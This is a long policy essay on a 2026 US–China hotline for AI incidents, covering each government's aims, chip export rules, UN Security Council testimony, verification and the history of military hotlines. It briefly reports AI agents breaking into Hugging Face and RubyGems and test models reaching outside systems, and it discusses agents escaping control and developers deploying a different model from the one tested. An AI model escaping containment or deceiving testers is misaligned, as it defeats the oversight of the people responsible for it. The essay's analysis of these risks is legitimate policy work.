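The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans should be in control, or of what. One concern is the runaway agents Bessent described. Another, according to Brown, is the Communist Party's hold on information. In September China's spy chief warned that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. When Xi speaks of guarding against the misuse of AI, he may mean these political threats as well as hacking.

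Trump claimed in his post of 24 September that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also". Xi's remarks a few hours later sounded different. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Yet China's official list of what the two presidents agreed contains no limit on AI development. Trump was wrong about China's public position, but Beijing accepted about as little regulation in the September agreement as he did.

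The Tsinghua scholars Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian make a narrower case that is closer to Bessent's. They think cooperation on AI safety does not require trust, and they do not make cooperation depend on chips or on a new world order for AI. Their arguments show that a technical warning line has support in China, though they don't speak for the government.

### The new organisation and open models

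China has also been building its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Roytburg reports that none of them was a major Western democracy, and that Beijing pitched the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and avoid domination by a few American companies. Neither government's September text gives the organisation a role in the incident channel.

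The organisation still matters to the talks because it gives Beijing another place to promote its ideas and a group of governments with similar complaints. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against letting safety become a pretext for denying countries technology. Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of regulation that would favour a few top models over open ones. Yuyuan Tantian similarly called for more countries to have a voice in the AI Dialogue. In Shenzhen on 18 November, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, as Stan reported from the official English translation.

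Open models are part of the same offer. A government that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download a Chinese one and run it on its own machines without an American company's permission. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, also gave the Security Council a safety argument for open models. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, in the best-known AI accident of the year, staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead.

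Bessent's worry about open models is still reasonable, because a model that doesn't refuse to work on an attack would help a criminal as well as it helped Hugging Face. But the Hugging Face case makes it hard to treat open models simply as a Chinese hazard that Beijing should warn everyone else about.

Xi's most concrete request was for looser export controls on advanced chips, one of his top requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. Stanciuc reported that Beijing had sought to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue, but the negotiators in New York had left them out. China therefore accepted the channel without any publicly known concession on chips in return.

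### The chip rule of November 2026

Eight weeks later, Washington tightened the controls. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

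Anyone selling advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil also needs a licence, because the department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify who is using the chips. The rule exempts the systems of online retailers and social media companies.

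The timing was due in large part to a scandal at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over chips that may have gone to China. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

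The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to a Commerce Department statement reported in The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bessent therefore led the AI talks with China while running a department that was cutting off China's access to computing power. He apparently sees no contradiction. If the aim is to stay ahead and hear about accidents in time, denying chips and exchanging warnings serve it equally well.

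Beijing objected on 17 November, when Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the two countries' common understandings (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)). China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a reaction.

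The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November and was warm. Xi broke with protocol to greet Trump at the airport. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about AI, trade and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned an action plan for "strategic stability" but not the chip controls, the Nvidia scandal, rare earths or the trade truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). American officials had said before the meeting that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia.

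There is little evidence that the chip rule stalled the incident channel. Neither president announced any progress on the channel, but they announced little progress on anything, and if Beijing had wanted to punish Washington through the AI talks, it could have suspended them openly. Stan quotes a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai who expected the Nvidia scandal to be "in the room" even if nobody discussed chips. But the same article reports that a risk analyst thought an AI security hotline was still possible.

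Beijing is more likely to carry out its side of the agreement gradually. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once. "They'll do it step by step," he said. He was speaking about relations in general, but Beijing could easily handle the incident channel this way. Without breaking the agreement, it could name an office one month, agree on a form for messages a few months later, and pause whenever Washington tightened the chip rules again.

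### What each side gains if nobody calls

Both presidents benefit from the channel even if it never carries a message. Trump can tell Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who also asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, that he has arranged some without signing a treaty. Washington also gets a written promise from China. If a Chinese system did serious damage and Beijing kept quiet, American officials could accuse Beijing of breaking its word, which they could not easily have done before September. George Chen of The Asia Group told Sedensky that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Because the United States proposed the mechanism, that precedent is useful to a Treasury Secretary who wants to spread American practices.

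The channel raises Xi's standing. Bessent described it as a link between the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", which ranks China above every country except the United States. The agreement makes Beijing look responsible to the countries it is courting for its new organisation, and lets it ask why a partner in AI safety should be denied chips. It also gives the two governments another reason to keep meeting. Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar in Taiwan, told Reuters that Xi's goal at the summits was to drag things out and keep talking. Shen was less critical, saying he expected the next summit to be about stability, "and that's enough".

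Bessent's stated aims are harder to meet if nobody uses the line. If an agent escapes or a terrorist group misuses a model, he needs someone in Beijing to report it, and the Tsinghua scholars' hopes also depend on such reports. So the two leaders already have much of what they wanted from the channel, while the people who argued for it on safety grounds do not yet have what they wanted. That may help explain why the presidents could agree so quickly on a channel that neither government had worked out how to run.

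### What each would refuse

The two governments' versions of the channel would conflict if, for example, criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese open model, removed its safeguards and used it to break into an American bank. Bessent's concerns suggest that Washington would want Beijing to tell it about the attack. A Chinese official could reply that the developer has no connection to the criminals and cannot see what they are doing, since the model runs on the criminals' own computers. If Beijing accepted a duty to report such cases, it might seem to accept responsibility for every copy of every Chinese model. It would also give Americans who want to restrict those models another argument. The administration is already considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to AsiaOne.

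In the other case, someone on an American server uses AI to produce thousands of convincing videos attacking the Communist Party, and they spread across China. Given the spy chief's warning, Beijing might well consider this a serious AI incident and ask Washington to stop it. American officials would probably consider it political speech, or at most a matter for the platforms, and would not want a safety hotline used for censorship requests.

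The disagreements go beyond individual messages. Washington would resist giving the members of China's new organisation a say in the rules, an idea close to what Trump rejected at the UN. It has also kept chips out of the talks and would object to any link between reporting accidents and easing export controls. Beijing is unlikely to accept American "values" as the basis for testing models, or a list of incidents that Washington has drawn up alone.

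Accidents with a system that a company in one of the two countries is running should be easier to report. If an American or Chinese lab loses control of an agent it is testing, the lab knows what happened and can still do something about it. A warning would not require either government to take a position on open models, censorship or chips.

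## The case that a channel is too little, or a risk in itself

Some critics want governments to prevent accidents with runaway AI agents, and they object that even a prompt and honest warning through the channel comes after an agent has escaped. Others are more worried that the channel could do harm, by reassuring people too easily or by giving a rival a convenient way to lie.

### What the Security Council heard

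On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council had discussed AI more generally at formal meetings in July 2023 and December 2024, both listed in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and again in September 2025.

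Amodei, who spoke by video, was most worried about misuse, such as terrorists building biological weapons, and about models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered both serious enough for the Council, and not just for economic or technology ministries. Roytburg reports that he proposed three steps, with narrow agreements such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons first, verification second and a global alert system last.

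Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that he also asked for "common standards" for testing models and for dealing with loss of control and misuse.

Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting, which was closer to what the presidents announced two days later. He also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

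Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted far more than an incident channel. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that developers be required to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would require liability insurance. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, so something like the incident channel is one item on his list. He did not accept that the companies are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, adding that nobody should count on them to do so.

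The accidents of 2026 support his case for prevention. In May, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. A hotline could have carried news of any of these across a border, but it would not have improved the containment of the tests. That requires someone to inspect the test network before the agent runs in it and to have the power to stop the test.

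### What verification would add

Verification gives a government a way to check what has happened, including when nobody has sent a message, whereas a notification gives it only the other government's account.

The difference between a hotline and inspections is largest when no accident is reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a Chinese lab has had a serious loss-of-control accident this year, and that Beijing would report three in ten such accidents. A year without a message lowers Washington's estimate to about 7 per cent. If inspectors would find nine in ten such accidents, an inspection that found none would lower it to about 1 per cent. A government's silence is weak evidence that no accident has happened unless that government reports nearly every accident.

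Verification can also begin before anything has gone wrong. Under Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons, for example, notification alone would mean that a government told the others after it discovered a model helping someone grow a dangerous virus. With verification, outside testers would ask the model for that help before its release and see whether it refused. They would then have to check that the company was running the version it had submitted, because a developer could submit a model that refuses and deploy a different one.

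Biological weapons also show that a promise may achieve little without checks. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans countries from developing them, with or without AI. Amodei's ban would therefore add little for governments unless it also put specific duties on AI companies. The convention provides no way to verify compliance, a gap that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed out (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

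AI would probably be harder to inspect than missiles. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a model is a set of files that a company can copy, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like any other from above. Inspectors who went inside would see trade secrets. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's aim as an unprecedented regime of AI arms control, which may be essential and will be hard to achieve.

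Amodei's views on China make it more difficult still. Lim and Kok reported that in an essay of 12 September he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a commentary on his June essay, says he treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that separate themselves from autocracies. He can consistently want both that separation and the inspections, since governments that trust each other have less need to inspect. But China would be unlikely to accept checks on its labs unless American companies, including Anthropic, accepted similar ones.

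### Why advocates would start with the line anyway

Advocates concede most of this. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher who considers the channel easily achievable, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition between the two countries. Companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage, and Washington's proposal gives them no role in the mechanism.

Advocates of the channel answer that warnings would still be needed even with prevention. Governments license aircraft and pilots, and planes still crash. Bengio's licensed labs would also have accidents, which is presumably why he wants a reporting mechanism as well. The remaining dispute is about the order of these steps. Amodei puts the alert system last, after countries have made promises and found ways to check them, which could take many years. Two governments could staff a secure link in a few months, and it may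 be all they have if an agent escapes next spring.

This seems right as a defence of setting up the channel. It doesn't answer the complaint that the accidents themselves will go on happening.

The larger programme also has opponents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He was objecting to rules and institutions, not hotlines. Canada and 19 other countries had called for stronger oversight the day before he spoke, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

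Clément Delangue of Hugging Face raised a different objection, telling the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet requirements for extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. A university group that wanted to release an open model might be unable to pay for the tests. This is a serious problem for licensing, and Bengio lists concentrated power as a global threat but did not explain how licences would avoid adding to it. The objection is much weaker against a warning line, under which a company would be asked only for a report after an accident.

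### Do hotlines lead to limits?

A more hopeful defence of the channel is that it could lead to something stronger. At the Security Council, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present to the dawn of the atomic age and called for regulation "just as with the atom back then". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did often agree on a way to communicate shortly before they agreed on a limit.

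| Agreement on communication | Limit that followed | How each side could check the limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963: direct link between Washington and Moscow | August 1963: ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Instruments that detect such tests from a distance |
| September 1971: duty to report nuclear accidents, and a better hotline | May 1972: caps on missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites |
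| September 1987: centres for exchanging notifications | December 1987: ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site, as well as satellites |

The hotlines were less influential than their dates suggest. In each case the two governments had been negotiating about the weapons for years before they agreed on a hotline. Talks on a test ban began in 1958, those on strategic missiles in 1969 and those on medium-range missiles in 1981. The 1971 agreements came out of the strategic missile talks, so in that case arms control led to the hotline agreements rather than the reverse.

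The limits also tended to leave out what was difficult to check. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. By 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors at its missile bases, and the two kinds of measure worked together. Each side told the other how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors went to count them.

Rivals can have a hotline for decades without agreeing on limits. India and Pakistan have had one between their militaries since 1971, but no treaty caps their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China have no such treaty either, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since their Defense Telephone Link opened in 2008. Neither hotline led to a limit, though there is no sign that either prevented one.

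The channel of 2026 looks more like these cases than like 1963. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating a cap on training or a ban on any kind of model, and Trump says he doesn't want one. The most promising exception is Bessent's hope that the AI Dialogue will compare ways of testing models before release. If the two governments agreed on how to measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon, they would have part of what they need to verify a ban on such models. The hotline would not give them any of this, so the testing talks probably matter more to anyone who hopes for limits.

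### False comfort

Even if the channel is unlikely to lead to rules, leaders might use it as an excuse for not having any. When voters ask about runaway AI, a leader can point to an agreement with the other AI superpower, although the agreement leaves every lab free to carry on as before. The Security Council's record shows how much discussion can happen without producing rules. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes how the Council has debated AI repeatedly, issued statements and heard warnings from experts and executives. The Council held another informal discussion on 2 September, three weeks before Amodei spoke.

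So far there is little evidence that the hotline has displaced stronger measures. Trump was already attacking international control of AI before he approved it, and he would almost certainly have refused binding rules even without it. The danger is that after a serious accident, the public may demand limits on what companies can test, and the two governments could offer a faster hotline instead.

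Advocates can reply that accident reports often make rules more likely. Aviation regulators learned much of what to require from crash investigations. But crash investigators publish their findings, while a message between two governments may stay secret for decades. The advocates' argument is much stronger if the two sides review each incident afterwards, as Godek and Elmgren propose, and regulators and developers learn the results.

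A hotline can also give officials false comfort. A duty officer might take its silence as good news, which the arithmetic above does not justify. James Fanell, a retired captain and former director of intelligence for the US Pacific Fleet, raised a related concern about an earlier plan for a hotline to Beijing. He warned that the United States might come to depend on the phone and then find in a crisis that China did not pick up. Depending on the line would be worse than having none if it led officials to neglect their own ways of finding out what was happening.

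### Deception, delay and exposure

Other critics of that earlier plan suggested that China might deliberately answer late to delay an American response when time was short. An AI channel would be easier to use for deception, because "our agent escaped" is a believable excuse for hostile behaviour.

Suppose Chinese military hackers get into the network of a power company in Texas, and the company's staff notice. Beijing sends a notification falsely claiming that a university's test agent has escaped and that engineers are shutting it down. It asks the Americans to leave the affected machines running so that the engineers can trace the agent's copies. Washington agrees to wait six hours, and the hackers use the time to hide themselves deeper in the network. The Americans also send Beijing a list of the accounts they have found the hackers using, so the hackers can work out which accounts are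 still undetected.

This story could happen without a hotline. An embassy could deliver the same lie, and American leaders would very likely try to contact Beijing by some route before going into a fight with China. But a dedicated line would deliver the lie faster and might make it more persuasive, because the officials at the other end would be expecting reports of this kind.

Some simple habits would remove much of the danger. The power company should disconnect the machines at once, whatever Beijing asks. American officials should request details that they can compare with their own records, and should not volunteer what they have found. The prospect of being doubted the next time, even when a warning is true and urgent, ought to discourage either government from lying routinely. But it would do little to discourage a lie on the eve of a war over Taiwan, when a few hours' delay might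 matter more to Beijing than the channel's future. The deception objection is therefore weak for ordinary accidents but strong for the most dangerous crises. In those crises, American officials could reasonably respond to a notification by looking for an accident, but they shouldn't lower their defences because of it.

An honest message also carries risks, because it may reveal the sender's capabilities or weaknesses. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok. American officials who believe the accusation will be even warier of telling Beijing what an escaped model can do, especially if the model has found an unfixed security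 hole in thousands of American networks.

Elmgren and Koh's rule of sending only technical facts helps with some of this, provided that officials choose the facts carefully. In the invented case of the Ohio hospitals, the technicians could use a list of addresses and accounts to restore their systems without learning how the agent broke in. But if an agent is still spreading through a security flaw that nobody else knows about, a warning that leaves out the flaw will not stop the damage. An official would then have to decide within an hour or so whether to give a rival government a working method of attack, and would need advice from someone who understood both the flaw and how many American systems shared it.

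## Whether past hotlines between Beijing and Washington were answered

The most common doubt about the incident channel is that nobody in Beijing will answer, and the history of earlier hotlines gives good grounds for it. In crises between the two militaries, Chinese officials have often taken a day or more to respond to the Americans, and in 2023 China's defence minister refused a call. But some of the best-known unanswered calls did not go over a hotline, and Beijing did answer when it feared an attack.

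### How a call gets through

The two governments have two main direct lines. They announced the first, a secure telephone link between the presidents, in April 1998. The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008, after years of American requests, and gained video in 2015. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the fullest recent history of these lines, also mentions a hotline on cybercrime from 2016. Of the existing lines, that one is the most similar to an AI hotline, but it plays no part in any of the crises the paper describes.

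To use the Defense Telephone Link, one government asks the other for a call. If the other side agrees, the two fix a time, and senior officials then speak over an encrypted connection. *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, a 2024 China Brief study, explains that each stage needs official approval and that the other side has 48 hours to respond. It lists the same wait for the other main line, which connects the presidents. But nothing in the 2008 agreement prevents top officials from talking immediately, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, so a government that wants to take a call can do so within minutes.

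Very few people in Beijing have the authority to accept a hotline call, and many others can delay it. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that the staff who answered would promise to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen". Even the defence minister has limited authority, so when he declines a call, someone above him has probably made the decision. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and China Brief describes his job as largely military diplomacy.

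### Seven cases

| Crisis | Who called, and how | Response | How contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999 | President Clinton, by telephone to President Jiang | Refused for several days | The presidents spoke a week after the bombing |
| Aircraft collision near Hainan, 2001 | US ambassador, to the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours | Diplomats negotiated the crew's release |
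| Surveillance ship surrounded, 2009 | US officials, by telephone | No answer at first | Military officials talked about 24 hours later |
| Underwater drone seized, 2016 | US Navy, by radio | Acknowledged, then ignored | China returned the drone five days later |
| Fear of an American attack, 2020 | General Milley, by Defense Telephone Link | Answered | No break in contact |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Secretary Austin and General Milley | Could not reach their counterparts | Military talks stayed largely frozen until late 2023 |
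| Balloon shot down, 2023 | Austin, by Defense Telephone Link | Refused | Diplomats met two weeks later, but the defence ministers did not talk until April 2024 |

The Belgrade case is the closest to what the incident channel is meant for, because one government had done terrible harm that it said was accidental. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the wrong building, and Clinton wanted to explain this to Jiang Zemin. Jiang refused to take the call for days and suspended contacts between the two militaries. The two presidents had used their new line a year earlier to discuss India's nuclear tests, so the equipment was not at fault.

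In April 2001 an American EP-3 spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members. The 12-hour silence that Freeman and McFarland report came after the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the foreign ministry through ordinary diplomatic channels rather than over a hotline, though people often cite the incident as an unanswered hotline. Some accounts do say that Washington tried the presidents' line. The Defense Telephone Link did not exist yet. The crew went home after eleven days, once Washington had sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

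The clearest refusal came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was studying the weather. Within hours, Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. Wei declined, although the Americans believed the two sides had set up the link for this kind of event. Austin first spoke to Wei's eventual successor, Dong Jun, fourteen months later. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many efforts to improve relations.

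The four other cases are less well known. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy when Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship in 2009, told Fortune that the telephone in Beijing "just rang". The 2016 drone incident is weak evidence about hotlines, because the Americans used the radio and seem not to have tried the Defense Telephone Link. In 2022 China was angry that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, and also suspended the regular meetings on safety at sea, according to the South China Morning Post.

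General Milley did reach his Chinese counterpart in 2020. Ruhl quotes him as reportedly saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." According to Freeman and McFarland, participants in Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers, had told the Pentagon that the Chinese military was worried. Milley therefore knew before he called that his counterpart needed reassurance.

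Only one of the seven approaches got a prompt and useful answer. But only two of them, in 2020 and 2023, clearly went over the Defense Telephone Link. China took one of those calls and refused the other, and two calls are far too few to estimate how often it answers the link. The public also hears about refusals more easily than successes, because the Pentagon tends to announce refusals. Milley's calls, by contrast, became known only through a book published the following year.

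Chinese officials have answered many calls outside crises. Sedney recalled that they picked up when the Americans tested the 2008 line and thanked them for Chinese holiday greetings. In September 2024, after months of delay, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific, spoke to General Wu Yanan, who commanded Chinese forces in the south. These contacts show that the lines work and that Chinese officers can talk to Americans when their leaders approve, but not what would happen in an emergency.

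China's hotlines with its neighbours are more informative. At least six connect Chinese and Indian units along the disputed border, and the officers in charge can talk immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. China Brief calls this border system the only Chinese hotline that works for immediate crisis management. China also agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good, but left calls from the Philippines unanswered during a dispute at sea in 2023. It seems readiest to answer when the matter is local and practical, or when it is on good terms with the caller.

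### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

Chinese leaders object that military hotlines can make the other side more reckless. If an American spy plane flying close to the Chinese coast hit a Chinese fighter, and a quick call could settle the matter, such flights would become less risky for Washington and the next plane might fly closer. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing sees hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make drivers feel safe enough to go faster. China wants the United States to cut back these flights or end them.

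The same reasoning helps to explain the refusal in 2023. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks and had seriously violated international norms by shooting the balloon down. From Beijing's point of view, Washington had destroyed Chinese property and, a few hours later, wanted a call between generals to ease tensions. Taking the call might have suggested that the shootdown was a misunderstanding the two militaries could resolve between themselves.

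The objection is coherent, and economists would call it moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears some of the consequences. It is harder to show that hotlines have had this effect. American spy planes were flying near China long before the Defense Telephone Link opened, and they kept flying even after China had shown that it might not answer.

Beijing may also use silence to put pressure on the caller. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication" to show resolve and prevent accidental escalation. China Brief concludes that a refusal usually means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation, while an answer means they are worried. That fits 2020, when they feared an attack and answered, and 2023, when they refused a call after the balloon had been shot down. But an American president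 would be unwise to rely on this pattern, because silence can also mean that nobody in Beijing has made a decision yet.

This last possibility gets the most attention in the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, an August 2026 manual based on more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. It finds that Chinese leaders won't respond until they have agreed on the cause of the crisis, their position and the outcome they want. An early call between presidents can make matters worse, since a Chinese leader who doesn't yet know what happened may take a rigid public position to protect himself. The manual warns Americans not to treat the delay as hostile.

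A hotline with simpler rules could help a good deal if Beijing is silent because information moves slowly and few people are authorised to speak, but a better line will not help much if the silence is meant to apply pressure. Both causes probably contributed in the cases above. The ministry's 2023 statement sounds like a deliberate snub. In 2001, according to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders probably received limited and distorted information, which delayed their decisions. According to the manual, decision-making has become somewhat quicker under Xi, although subordinates still hesitate to pass bad news upwards.

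### The Moscow–Washington link

American officials' expectations of a hotline come largely from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow opened their link in August 1963, after messages between them had moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis (Miller 2020). The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the "red telephone" of legend. Written text gave leaders time to read a message carefully and consult their advisers before replying.

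Moscow was the first to use its hotline with Washington in a crisis. On 5 June 1967, as war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message, and Johnson replied the same morning. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI notification would similarly be meant to keep the other government from misreading an incident.

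In research for Founders Pledge on hotlines, Ruhl categorised about 86 per cent of the declassified messages from that war as crisis management and about 5 per cent as threats. The rest were unclear.

The link was less successful in October 1973, during the next big Arab–Israeli war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain to President Richard Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. A day later Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the region, and the United States put its forces, including the nuclear ones, on higher alert. The crisis got worse before it eased, even though the two governments were reading each other's messages. There is also no known use of the link in 1983, when a NATO exercise led some Soviet officials to fear a real attack.

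The Soviet Union and the United States used their hotline dozens of times, and the American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". Chinese scholars give reasons why China behaves differently. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could be open with each other because they were militarily balanced, while China cannot because it is weaker. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts building up and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others.

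If Hu is right, China should become readier to talk as its forces catch up. There is little sign of this so far. China was much stronger in 2023 than in 2001, and it still refused the call. Fear may matter more than the balance of forces. Soviet and American leaders both remembered how close they had come to nuclear war over Cuba, but Washington and Beijing have shared no comparable scare. Beijing did answer in 2020, when its fear was real but one-sided.

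### Slow lines that might fail in a war

Ruhl also found two technical weaknesses. The first is slowness. On the Defense Telephone Link, the 48-hour delay comes mostly from the procedure for arranging a call, so a faster cable would not shorten it. The two governments could fix this by agreeing to let certain messages go straight through, as calls do on China's border with India.

The other weakness is that the lines may not survive a war. Hotlines tend to combine Cold War equipment with modern technology, and a nuclear explosion, an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack could disable them. Smaller accidents have disabled them too, as in 1965, when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable of the Moscow–Washington link. The details of today's systems are secret, so nobody outside government can be sure how fragile they are.

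A hotline for AI accidents may not need to survive a nuclear war, but an AI agent spreading through telephone and internet networks could disable the connection officials need to report the incident. The governments could guard against this by adding a second route that doesn't depend on the public internet and testing both routes regularly.

Freeman and McFarland favour a text-only line, which Ruhl has proposed. Text would be easier to protect from damage. It could also let a junior Chinese official press the equivalent of a "received" button, which would commit Beijing to nothing, while the leadership decides how to reply. This would not prevent a deliberate refusal to answer, but it would let Washington distinguish a message that someone is reading from one that has been lost.

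### Military contacts in 2026

Contact between the two militaries is now much better than it was in 2023. It began to recover after Biden met Xi in November 2023, but a year later Dong Jun declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported this as the first such breakdown in a year. The recovery resumed under Trump. At the annual defence policy talks in December 2025, the American side again asked for a wider range of contacts, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department).

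China has also been asking for more contact. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should "make better use of communication channels", including military ones, according to The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way* (2026). In July a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" and that his department was repairing "a once broken" channel. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador listed four red lines for Washington, including Taiwan, Robson (2026) reported in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

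At the September summit, the two sides also promised to sign a military memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Officials from both sides then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November in a working group on crisis communications. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

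The Pentagon calls that working group annual, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) counts the November meeting as only the fourth since the two countries set the group up in 2020.

The memorandum has taken longer than the promise implied. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, relaying a report from Hong Kong, said that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. If this second-hand account is right, Beijing isn't always the one causing delay. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for communication on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum by then.

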